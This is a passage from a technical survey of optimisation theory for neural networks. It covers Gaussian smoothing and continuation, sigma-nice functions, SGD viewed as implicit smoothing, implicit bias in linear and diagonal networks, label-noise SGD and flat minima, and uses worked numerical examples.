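Smoothing does select between wells of different widths. Suppose the loss is zero except for two wells shaped like upside-down Gaussian curves. One has depth 0.6 and width 1 and is centered at $x = 0$. The other has depth 1 and width 0.1 and is centered at $x = 5$. The narrow well contains the global minimum.

Smoothing a Gaussian well of width $w$ produces another Gaussian well, with width $\sqrt{w^2 + s^2}$ and a depth multiplied by

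$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + s^2}}$$

At $s = 1$, the narrow well's depth falls from 1 to about 0.10, and the wide well's falls from 0.6 to about 0.42. At $s = 2$, the narrow well no longer has a minimum, and the function's only minimum lies near 0.05. A run that starts there and follows the minimum as $s$ shrinks ends at the bottom of the wide well, with a loss of −0.6 instead of −1. Slower or more accurate tracking would not help, because the path leads to the wrong well.

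The effect is much stronger with more parameters. If each well has the same width in all $d$ directions, the shrink factor is raised to the power $d$. In ten dimensions at $s = 1$, the narrow well has a depth of about $10^{-10}$ and the wide one about 0.019. The wide well also becomes the deeper of the two with much less smoothing, once $s$ exceeds 0.033 in ten dimensions compared with 0.135 in one.

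Smoothing therefore prefers wide basins, and this preference is a selection rule rather than a guarantee of the lowest loss. The rule also applies when the losses are equal. If both wells had depth 1, their smoothed depths at $s = 1$ would be 0.10 and 0.71, and continuation would again end in the wide one. For small $s$ one can read the preference from the expansion

$$f_s(\theta) \approx f(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

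where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameters. Between two minima of equal loss, the one with less total curvature has the lower smoothed loss. An experimenter who wants the narrow basin can't get it from this rule, though perturbing some parameters more than others would change which basins count as wide.

A different kind of average can protect narrow wells to some extent. Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026), in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, object that ordinary smoothing gives equal weight to the gradients from competing basins. They smooth $e^{-f/\lambda}$ instead of $f$ and then take $-\lambda$ times the logarithm, which gives exponentially more weight to perturbations with a low loss. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of this weighting. For the two wells above, with $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the narrow well stays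 deeper in one dimension, at 0.66 against 0.51, but the wide well is deeper in two dimensions, at 0.42 against 0.33. A lower temperature would make the narrow well deeper again, but an algorithm that estimates the average from random draws must still draw points inside the well, and the chance of that falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

### Convex envelopes and a bound on the final loss

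There are infinitely many ways to turn a loss into a convex function, so the choice of a Gaussian average needs a justification. The ideal easy problem would be to minimize the convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the loss. It has the same minimum value as the loss, but for most losses nobody can compute it efficiently.

Mobahi and Fisher, in *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes*, connect Gaussian smoothing to convex envelopes. As *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) summarises their result, the heat equation gives the optimal choice of both the convex starting problem and the deformation. The loss at each point is treated as an initial temperature, and Gaussian smoothing describes how that heat spreads. The choice is optimal in how well the deformation makes the loss convex, but the path can still miss the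 global minimum, as the two wells show. The smoothed loss also differs from the convex envelope. The double well's envelope has its minimum at −1.036, while the smoothed function's minimum is at −0.42 when it first becomes convex.

In a companion paper, Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, bound the loss at the end of the path. Their argument starts from the heat equation in the form

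$$\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial s} = s\,\Delta f_s$$

where $\Delta f_s$ is the trace of the smoothed loss's Hessian. Along a path of stationary points the gradient is zero, so the movement of the point does not itself change the loss. The loss at the tracked point therefore changes at the rate $s\,\Delta f_s$. At a minimum this is never negative, which means that the loss can only fall or stay level as $s$ shrinks. In the double well it falls from −0.43 at $s = 0.577$ to −1.31.

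How far it falls depends on the curvature along the path, which nobody knows before running the method. Mobahi and Fisher substitute the worst case: the least curvature that any function could have at a point, given its value there and a number $\alpha$ that they call the optimisation complexity. This number is larger for functions with more rapid oscillation. Adding up the worst case along the path gives

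$$f(\hat x) \le w_1 f^\dagger + w_2 \sqrt{\alpha}$$

where $\hat x$ is the end point, $f^\dagger$ is the minimum of the initial smoothed loss, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not depend on $f$. For a single well of the form $-e^{-x^2/2}$, the worst-case curvature at the bottom equals the real one, so that part of the argument can't be improved in general.

The bound assumes a continuous path, which may not exist when there are folds or singular Hessians. One can compute $\alpha$ for a function written as a sum of Gaussian bumps, but a network's loss isn't given in that form. Hazan and colleagues add that the guaranteed precision depends on the function and cannot be made arbitrarily fine. Like Chen and Hao's result, the bound concerns only the final loss value.

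### Sigma-nice functions

Hazan and colleagues take a different approach. They define a class of functions for which graduated optimisation reaches the global minimum to any desired precision, and they prove how many steps it takes. A function is σ-strongly convex, for a number $\sigma > 0$, if its curvature is at least $\sigma$ in every direction. Writing $x^*_\delta$ for a minimum point of the smoothed loss $\hat f_\delta$, they call $f$ σ-nice if it meets two conditions for every $\delta > 0$:

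- Centring: for every $x^*_\delta$, some minimum point $x^*_{\delta/2}$ of the less smoothed loss lies within $\delta/2$ of it.
- Local strong convexity: $\hat f_\delta$ is σ-strongly convex within a distance $3\delta$ of $x^*_\delta$.

The algorithm searches a bounded convex region and starts with $\delta$ equal to half the region's diameter, which makes the smoothed loss strongly convex throughout. In each stage it runs SGD with gradients at randomly perturbed parameters, as above, until the smoothed loss is within $\sigma\delta^2/32$ of its minimum. It then halves $\delta$ and restricts the search to a ball around the point it has reached, with radius 1.5 times the new $\delta$.

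The proof shows that each stage ends at a point where the next smoothed loss is strongly convex. By strong convexity, an excess loss of $\sigma\delta^2/32$ puts the run within $\delta/4$ of $x^*_\delta$. By the centring condition, the next minimum is at most $\delta/2$ from $x^*_\delta$, so the run is within $3\delta/4$ of the next minimum. The next smoothed loss is strongly convex within $3\delta/2$ of its minimum, so the next stage starts well inside that region, and the argument repeats.

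The cost of a stage is proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\delta^2)$, so each halving of $\delta$ makes the next stage four times as expensive, and the last stages account for most of the work. To bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of the global minimum, the final $\delta$ must be proportional to $\varepsilon$. The total number of gradient steps is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of parameters $d$ does not appear in this rate, although it may influence $\sigma$ and the steepness of the loss. If only values of the loss are available and no gradients, the order rises to $d^2/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^4)$.

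The conditions correctly exclude the two wells. At a small $\delta$ the smoothed loss has its minimum in the narrow well, and at a slightly larger $\delta$ the minimum jumps to the wide well, 5 units away, which violates centring. But the conditions also exclude the tilted double well, where continuation succeeds. Uniform smoothing gives this loss the quadratic coefficient $2\delta^2 - 2$. At $\delta = 0.5$ the minimum is at −0.91 and the curvature at zero is −3, but zero lies within $3\delta = 1.5$ of the minimum, where the conditions require positive curvature. Halving $\delta$ from 1 still leads to the deeper well from every start. So σ-niceness is sufficient for success but not necessary, and Hazan and colleagues ask whether a more lenient property would suffice.

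### Weaker conditions and a displaced minimum

Several later papers relax the conditions. Sato and Iiduka (2025), in *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks*, study a version in which $\delta$ need not halve at each stage and the convex region can be smaller. They prove that it includes Rastrigin's function, a standard test problem that in one dimension is

$$x^2 - 10\cos(2\pi x) + 10$$

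This function is a wide bowl with many narrow dents, which makes it close to an ideal case for smoothing. A Gaussian average multiplies the cosine by $e^{-2\pi^2s^2}$ without changing the bowl's shape. The smoothed function has its minimum at zero for every $s$, and it is convex once $s$ exceeds about 0.52. The global minimum lies in the wide region here, unlike in the two-well example.

A second relaxation, from Sato and Iiduka (2023) in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, replaces strong convexity with two weaker properties near the smoothed minimum. The first is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The second is that the loss rises at least quadratically with distance from a single minimum point. Their example is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \zeta\sin^2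 x$, which under Gaussian smoothing is σ-nice for $\zeta$ below 0.5 and meets the relaxed conditions for $\zeta$ below about 6.37. The function is already convex for $\zeta$ below 0.5 and has separate local minima once $\zeta$ exceeds about 2.3, so the relaxed conditions extend the range to nonconvex cases, including some with several local minima.

A weaker result holds without any such conditions. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, point out that σ-nice functions are a small part of all non-convex functions and that the conditions are hard to check. Their method updates the parameters and the smoothing width together rather than in separate stages. If the width shrinks fast enough, the method reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Plain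 gradient descent has the same guarantee, so smoothing need not worsen the bound on the number of steps. The theorem does not establish whether smoothing leads to a better point.

Even where smoothing helps, it moves the minimum. In *Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing*, Yi, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on both the benefit and the shift, and call the result a coverage-optimality trade-off. Like Gal and colleagues, they smooth $e^{-f/\lambda}$, here with a Gaussian of variance $t$. They assume that $f$ is strongly convex in a ball around its global minimum and that $e^{-f/\lambda}$, treated as a probability density, places little weight far from that minimum. Under further conditions on the constants, the region where the smoothed loss is strongly convex grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. More starting points then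 lead to the smoothed minimum, but the bound on its distance from the true minimum also increases. The double well has the same trade-off under ordinary smoothing. At $s = 0.577$, every starting point leads to one minimum, but that minimum lies 0.61 from the one we want.

The remedy is again to start with a large $t$ and reduce it. Yi and colleagues prove that lowering $t$ and the temperature together can keep training inside the shrinking convex region until it ends near the global minimum. In high dimensions, however, their sufficient conditions require the weight outside the ball to fall like $1/d$, so most of the weight must lie around a single minimum from the start. They leave functions with several optima to future work.

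### Whether a network's loss meets the conditions

To support their conditions for networks, Hazan and colleagues plotted the loss of a small digit classifier along two directions: the gradient at a point where training had stalled, and the line from that point to the best weights they had found. Along that line, the loss looked strongly convex around the best weights, and smoothing removed the narrow valley where training had stalled. But the network's first layer alone has 3,000 weights, so two directions are very weak evidence for a condition that must hold in every direction.

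For an ordinary network, the σ-nice conditions fail over any large symmetric region because hidden units are interchangeable, as described in the first section. If the search region is a ball centred on zero, swapping two hidden units in the same layer keeps the parameters inside the region and changes neither the loss nor any distance, so it doesn't change the smoothed loss either. Under these conditions, the smoothed loss in the first stage is strongly convex over the whole region, so it has only one minimum. The swap must leave that minimum in place, which is possible only if the two units have identical parameters.

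The same reasoning works at every later stage. When the smoothing drops from $\delta$ to $\delta/2$, the new minimum and its exchanged copy both lie within $\delta/2$ of the old minimum, so they are at most $\delta$ apart. Both lie in the region of radius $3\delta/2$ where the new smoothed loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex function can't have two minima, so the copy is the same point, and the two units are still identical. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the minima converge to a global minimum where all hidden units in each layer are identical. Such a network can compute no more than a network with one hidden unit per layer. The loss is therefore not σ-nice on this region for any task that needs two different units, even one as simple as XOR.

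Flat directions are a second obstacle because, as $\delta$ shrinks, local strong convexity requires a curvature of at least $\sigma$ in every direction at the final minimum. A quadratic penalty can supply this curvature, but it treats hidden units alike and so does not remove the first obstacle. Sato and Iiduka's relaxation with a single minimum point also faces both obstacles if the first smoothed loss has only one minimum.

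Smoothing may still work on networks. The exchanged copies compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which of them a run reaches when a symmetric minimum splits. The conditions might also hold in a smaller region around one solution if a penalty removes the flat directions. But the run would have to start in that region, so whatever determines the starting point would also largely determine which solution the run reaches.

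### Stochastic gradient descent as smoothing

SGD already perturbs training at random, and there is an argument that it smooths the loss without anyone adding noise. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested this in 2018, and Sato and Iiduka worked out how much smoothing it should give. Let $\omega_t$ be the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the full gradient, so that SGD's update is

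$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla f(\theta_t) - \eta\omega_t$$

Now follow the point $y_t = \theta_t - \eta\nabla f(\theta_t)$, which is where a step with the full gradient would have gone. Then $\theta_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\omega_t$, and the next such point is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\omega_t - \eta\nabla f(y_t - \eta\omega_t)$$

The noise averages to zero, so taking the average over $\omega_t$ gives

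$$\mathbb{E}[y_{t+1}] = y_t - \eta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(y_t - \eta\omega_t)\bigr]$$

On average, $y$ takes a gradient descent step on a smoothed loss, with $\eta\omega_t$ as the perturbation. If the gradient for a single example has a variance of at most $\tau^2$, the average over a batch of $b$ examples has a variance of at most $\tau^2/b$. The degree of smoothing is then

$$\delta = \frac{\eta\,\tau}{\sqrt{b}}$$

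Raising the batch size from 128 to 8,192 at a fixed learning rate would make the smoothing eight times weaker. Lowering the learning rate during training would amount to graduated optimisation. Sato and Iiduka use the formula to explain why large batches tend to lead to sharp minima. They also prove that SGD with suitable schedules for the learning rate and batch size gets within $\varepsilon$ of the global minimum in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps. The proof assumes that the loss meets their relaxed conditions and that the run starts close enough to the first smoothed minimum.

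The result also extends to heavy-tailed noise, in which very large deviations are common enough that the variance may be infinite. The smoothing then decreases as a smaller power of the batch size. For example, if only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, halving the smoothing takes a batch eight times as large instead of four. The average of the loss over the noise must still be finite, which limits how fast the loss may grow at parameters far from zero. Deep ReLU networks without biases exceed this limit, but the usual normalisation layers bring them back within it.

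Sato and Iiduka's derivation makes the strong assumption that the noise $\omega_t$ has the same distribution wherever $y_t$ is. The gradient can be moved outside the average only if this holds, and they cite another group's measurements as partial support. But the noise is the difference between two gradients that both depend on the parameters. As in the two-weight model, there is no noise once a network fits every example exactly. The implicit smoothing therefore fades as the loss approaches zero, whatever the learning rate and batch size, and a fixed $\tau$ does not reflect this. Since $\tau$ is only an upper bound, the formula gives the maximum possible smoothing, and the actual amount can be anywhere from zero to that maximum.

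SGD's noise is also limited to certain directions, because it is always a combination of the gradients of individual examples, whereas noise drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform ball can point in any direction. With 50,000 training images and the 11.2 million parameters of a ResNet18, these gradients span less than half a percent of the dimensions at any one point. In the two-weight model, every example's gradient points along $(1, 1)$, so the noise never moves the weights along the line of solutions. A theorem about smoothing in all directions therefore needs further argument before it applies to SGD's noise.

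Finally, the averaging covers only the distance that gradient noise moves the weights in a single step. To make the double well convex, this perturbation needs a standard deviation of 0.577. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient noise would need a standard deviation of about 58, more than 30 times the steepest slope between the two minima. Much weaker noise can still carry a run over the ridge by accumulating over many steps, and this may be how the clothing-image network left its minimum after the switch to SGD. But the well still exists in that case, so a theorem about following the minimum of a smoothed loss does not predict where the run will go.

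## Theorems on which minimum gradient descent selects

Continuation and smoothing change the loss to change where training ends. Even on a fixed loss, gradient descent reaches some minima rather than others that fit equally well, a tendency researchers call implicit bias. In a few simple models, one can calculate exactly which minimum a run reaches.

### The smallest fit in linear regression

In linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the training set has a single example, with inputs 2 and 1 and the label 2. The weights $(a, b)$ fit it exactly when

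$$2a + b = 2$$

As in the two-weight model of the photographs, the solutions form a line. It includes (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2).

For a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is $(2a + b - 2)\,(2, 1)$, so every step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1). A run from (0, 0) therefore stays on points where $a = 2b$ and ends at (0.8, 0.4). The path meets the line of solutions at a right angle, so this is the solution nearest to the start. Because the start is the origin, it is also the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Its norm is 0.89, compared with 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 2).

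*Fit without fear* (2021) gives the argument for any number of examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the examples' input vectors, so gradient descent started from zero stays in the span of the data, the set of all such sums. That span contains only one exact fit, the one with the smallest L2 norm. The same holds with random batches, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that SGD with small enough steps converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point.

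In this model, the starting point therefore determines which exact fit gradient descent reaches. Training never changes the component of the start perpendicular to the data, so a run from (0.2, −0.4) ends at (1, 0). *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that varying the start yields every exact fit, and that the smallest-norm fit is not necessarily the best model. Choosing a start that leads to the wanted solution requires the same advance knowledge as centring a penalty on that solution.

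Adding a small quadratic penalty stops the starting point from determining which solution descent reaches, as it did in the photograph model. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that descent from any start then ends close to the smallest-norm fit, and that the distance from that fit shrinks at least proportionally as the penalty is weakened.

### The scale of the start in a diagonal network

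The bias changes if the same linear function has different parameters. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a "diagonal" linear network, in which each weight of the linear function is a difference of two squares:

$$a = p_1^2 - q_1^2, \qquad b = p_2^2 - q_2^2$$

The network can express the same functions as linear regression. All four parameters start at $\alpha$, the initialisation scale, so $a$ and $b$ start at zero. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

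With the residual $r = 2a + b - 2$, gradient flow changes $p_1$ at the rate $-4rp_1$ and $q_1$ at the rate $4rq_1$. One grows exponentially while the other shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays at $\alpha^2$. The same happens to $p_2$ and $q_2$ at half the rate. Solving these equations gives

$$a = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(2s), \qquad b = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(s)$$

where $s$ starts at zero and grows until the example fits. The ratio $a/b$ is then $2\cosh(s)$. If $\alpha$ is large, a tiny $s$ is enough to fit the example, and the ratio stays near 2, as in linear regression. If $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large, and then $a$ is many times larger than $b$.

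| Scale $\alpha$ | $a$ | $b$ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.197 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.253 | 1.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Among all exact fits, (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm and (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest L2 norm. Every run in the table reaches zero loss, so the shift from one of these solutions to the other comes only from the scale of the initial weights.

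Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, it reaches the exact fit that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

where the $\beta_i$ are the weights of the linear function. Near zero, $q$ grows like $z^2/4$, so for large $\alpha$ the formula behaves like the squared L2 norm. Far from zero, $q$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and for small $\alpha$ the formula is close to a multiple of the L1 norm. One might guess that the run simply ends at the exact fit whose parameters lie nearest to the start, as in linear regression. That guess gives the right limits but the wrong solutions in between.

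A moderately large $\alpha$ gives nearly the smallest L2 norm, but for some problems $\alpha$ must be exponentially small to give nearly the smallest L1 norm. In the table, $b$ is roughly equal to $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is small, so the solution approaches the L1 limit quickly as $\alpha$ shrinks. If the constraint were $a + 0.99b = 1$ instead, (1, 0) would still have the smallest L1 norm, but only by 1 percent over the best fit that uses only $b$. For $b$ to fall to 0.1, $\alpha$ would then have to be about $10^{-48}$. Deeper networks of the same kind, with cubes or higher powers in place of squares, need a much less extreme scale.

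Changing the relative sizes of the starting parameters is a second way to control which solution training reaches. If $p_2$ and $q_2$ start twice as large as $p_1$ and $q_1$, the large-scale limit for $2a + b = 2$ moves from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.5, 1). The small-scale limit stays at (1, 0), whatever the relative sizes. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies the standard two-layer version, where each weight is the product of an input-side and an output-side parameter, and finds that an imbalance between the two layers has the same effect as a larger scale. By the paper's formula, starting one parameter 19 times as large as the other is equivalent to multiplying the scale of a balanced start by about 9.5.

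These choices affect generalisation when only a few inputs matter. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs determine the label. Up to constant factors, the smallest-L1 fit needs about $10 \times \log 10{,}000 \approx 92$ examples to generalise well, and the smallest-L2 fit needs about 10,000. Starting near zero therefore helps here, but it makes training slower because zero is a saddle point, which gradient descent leaves slowly.

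### Lazy training and feature learning

The two limits are instances of a broader distinction. With $\alpha = 10$, training moves $p_1$ from 10 to 10.02 and $q_1$ from 10 to 9.98. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $p_1$ grows about a hundredfold. When parameters barely move, a network behaves like its linear approximation around the start:

$$f(\theta) \approx f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

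In the lazy regime, also known as the kernel regime, training is linear regression with the gradient $\nabla f(\theta_0)$ in place of the inputs. Gradient descent therefore reaches the exact fit nearest to its starting point, with distance measured in a way that the starting parameters determine. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the gradients change during training. No fixed distance of the kind used in the lazy regime reproduces the diagonal network's preference for a small L1 norm.

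The boundary of the lazy regime also depends on width. For a matrix that is the product of two factors with random starting entries, Woodworth and colleagues find that the boundary depends on the size of the starting matrix times the square root of the width. A wide model can therefore train lazily even when its initial outputs are small. In their experiments on filling in missing entries of a matrix, training from well below the boundary reached nearly the simplest matrix that fits, while training from above it did not. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were close to the edge of the lazy regime, so modest changes in scale could plausibly change which solution training finds.

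In classification, the length of training also affects which solution gradient descent reaches. The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and eventually leave any lazy regime. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that infinitely long training reaches the feature-learning bias even from an arbitrarily large initialization. Two runs from the same initialization that both classify every example correctly can therefore have different biases if one stops much earlier.

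### Noise in the labels

In regression, label-noise SGD adds a fresh random error of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to the label each time it uses an example. These errors keep changing the parameters slightly even after the model fits every example, whereas ordinary batch noise vanishes at zero loss.

A model with two parameters and the prediction $uv$ shows where these pushes lead. If the label is 1, the exact fits form the curve $uv = 1$. Write $r$ for the difference between the prediction and the noisy label. One step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $u$ by $u - \eta r v$ and $v$ by $v - \eta r u$, and some algebra gives

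$$u_{\text{new}}^2 - v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(u^2 - v^2)$$

Each step shrinks the imbalance between the parameters unless $r$ is zero. Without label noise, $r$ goes to zero and the imbalance stops changing. With label noise, $r^2$ averages about $\sigma^2$, so the parameters drift towards $u = v = 1$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the imbalance halves in roughly 7,000 steps, which takes $(u, v)$ from $(2, 0.5)$ to about $(1.52, 0.66)$.

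The trace of the Hessian on this curve is $u^2 + v^2$, so the drift leads to the flattest of the exact fits. In general, the jitter from label noise acts like the smoothing in the previous section, but only in the directions in which the noise moves the parameters, so it adds a weak push towards lower curvature. The loss counteracts any push off the set of minima, but it is constant along the set, so the parameters can drift along it.

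Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove a general theorem about this drift. They show that label-noise SGD approaches a stationary point of

$$L(\theta) + \rho\,R(\theta), \qquad \rho = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\log\!\left(I - \frac{\eta}{2}H(\theta)\right)$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $I$ the identity matrix. For small learning rates, $R$ is close to a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. For larger ones it penalises high curvatures more than proportionally. A larger learning rate, stronger noise or a smaller batch therefore strengthens the preference for flatness, and the common momentum setting of 0.9 multiplies $\rho$ by 10.

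The theorem assumes that:

- the network's outputs are smooth functions of its parameters;
- the learning rate stays below 2 divided by a bound on the curvature at the minima;
- the loss is not too flat just outside the set of minima;
- the run starts close to a point with nearly zero loss.

The theorem guarantees only that, within a polynomial number of steps, training comes close at least once to a point where the gradient of $L/\rho + R$ is small. That point need not be the flattest minimum. The result also does not hold for every kind of noise. Damian and colleagues give an example in which ordinary batch noise makes SGD cycle forever, so it cannot be minimising any fixed quantity. In their experiments, label noise also let networks escape bad starting solutions.

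Movement along the set of minima is slow. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes two stages of training, which takes about $1/\eta$ steps to reach the set of minima and then moves along it for about $1/\eta^2$ steps. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, that means thousands of steps to fit the data and millions to select among the solutions that fit it. The paper also reports that Adam reduces a different measure of sharpness from the one SGD reduces.

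### Two rules that disagree

In the model $uv$, every point on the curve computes the same function, so the drift changes only the parameters. In the diagonal network, it also changes the function. For the constraint $2a + b = 2$, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is at least $16|a| + 4|b|$, with equality when one parameter in each pair is zero. The minimum trace is 16 for $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, 14.4 for $(0.8, 0.4)$ and 8 for $(0, 2)$, which is the flattest solution. Label noise therefore favours the network that uses only the second input, whereas a small initialisation favours the one that uses only the first.

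Each step multiplies the product $p_i q_i$ by $1 - 4\eta^2 r^2 x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the input. Under gradient flow, this product stays at $\alpha^2$ and determines the solution. Label noise keeps shrinking it, as if the run had started from a smaller and smaller scale. Because the first input is twice the second, the product for $a$ shrinks four times as fast at first, which gradually favours $b$.

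Damian and colleagues cite an earlier proof by HaoChen and co-authors that label noise recovers a sparse solution in this kind of network. HaoChen's theorem assumes that the inputs have equal average size, in which case the solution with the smallest trace also has the smallest L1 norm. An experimenter who wants a sparse solution from label noise should therefore first rescale the inputs to equal average size.

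*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that label noise also moves a wide two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime. Training counts as lazy while every hidden unit's input weights stay within $1/\sqrt{m}$ of their initial values, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. Label noise makes the output weights oscillate, and these oscillations shrink the input weights until the network leaves the regime. In the theorem, this takes time proportional to $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the noise level, so halving the noise quadruples the time. In a second phase, the units align with the true solution. The proof requires an extremely small learning rate, but it suggests that enough label noise can cancel the effect of a large initialization.

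### Flatness and generalisation

Researchers are interested in flat minima largely because they hope these minima generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two hypotheses that people often merge: that flat minima generalise better, and that gradient descent tends to find minima with a large volume around them. Damian and colleagues' theorem supports a version of the second hypothesis for training with label noise, but the first needs separate evidence.

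The model $uv$ illustrates a standard objection to the claim that flatter minima generalise better. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they must generalise equally well, yet their traces are 2 and about 100. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) credits Dinh and co-authors with this argument for ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. The paper also gives convex problems in which flat minima of the training loss generalise poorly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, can fail in the same way.

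In classification with logistic loss, a network that has memorised wrong labels can reach an arbitrarily flat solution simply by growing more confident. The loss for an example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ measures how confidently the network gives the training label. Its second derivative is close to $e^{-m}$ for large $m$, or about 0.00005 at $m = 10$. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs arbitrarily flat solutions for any choice of labels, but also proves that flatness can imply generalisation within certain regions of the data.

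In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led larger networks to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation and calibration. They argue that sharpness depends on the function a network learns, so a complicated function may need a sharp minimum.

Label noise does not always favour flatness either. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses deep linear networks with several outputs. It starts from earlier results that SGD approximately minimises the loss plus $\eta/4$ times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among exact fits, SGD is then biased towards those where the gradient fluctuates least, which are not necessarily the flattest.

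A small case makes the difference visible. A network multiplies an input of ±1 by $u$, then by $v_1$ and $v_2$ to give two outputs. The first should equal the input, and the second should be zero, so every exact fit has $uv_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 0$. If the label noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then

$$\text{trace} = \frac{1}{u^2} + 2u^2, \qquad \text{fluctuation} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{u^2} + (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)\,u^2$$

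When both outputs have equal noise, the fluctuation is proportional to the trace, so SGD favors the flattest solution, whose trace is 2.83. With $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, the fluctuation is smallest near $u^2 = 0.1$, so SGD favors a sharper solution, with a trace of 10.25. Reducing $\sigma_1$ further makes the favored solution sharper, without limit.

This is compatible with Damian and colleagues' theorem, because their networks have one output and one noise level. Xu and colleagues proved their result for the minimum of the modified loss rather than for SGD itself, but they observed the same sharpening in several nonlinear architectures. Changing which labels are noisy can therefore move training in either direction along the set of exact fits.

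### How long SGD takes to cross a ridge

The results so far concern movement along a connected set of minima. When a ridge separates two minima, noise can carry a run across it if training lasts long enough. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate the wait with large-deviation theory, which studies the probabilities of rare events. The expected number of steps to reach a global minimum from a start $x$ grows like

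$$e^{E(x)/\eta}$$

where $E(x)$ depends on the heights of the ridges and on the noise. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, climbing from a minimum to a ridge that is higher by $\Delta f$ contributes $2\Delta f/\sigma^2$ to the cost of a route.

In the tilted double well of the first section, the ridge is 0.717 above the right minimum. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 4$, which is about 14 times too weak to smooth the ridge away, the exponential factor for leaving the right well is about 7,800. Halving the learning rate squares this factor to about 60 million. The number of steps needed to leave also includes a factor that varies less steeply, so these figures show how the wait grows rather than its exact length. The exponential factor for leaving the deeper left well is 14 million at $\eta = 0.01$, so a long run spends most of its time on the left.

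When a function has more than two minima, the local minimum that is hardest to leave can determine the average time SGD takes to reach the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues studied a function of two variables with three minima and started SGD near the middle one. The global minimum lay on one side, but some runs first fell into the minimum on the other side, which was deeper than the middle one and so harder to leave. These runs dominated the average time. Over 500 runs at each learning rate $\eta$, the average grew with $1/\eta$ about as the theory predicts.

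The estimate is for reaching the lowest loss, so it doesn't distinguish between solutions that share that loss. In the double well without its tilt, both barriers have the same height, so the exponential factors are equal in both directions. The main theorem also assumes that noise acts in every direction at every point, but batch noise in an overparameterised network does not. Once a run with only batch noise reaches a connected set of exact fits, it stays there.

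### Posterior odds and the local learning coefficient

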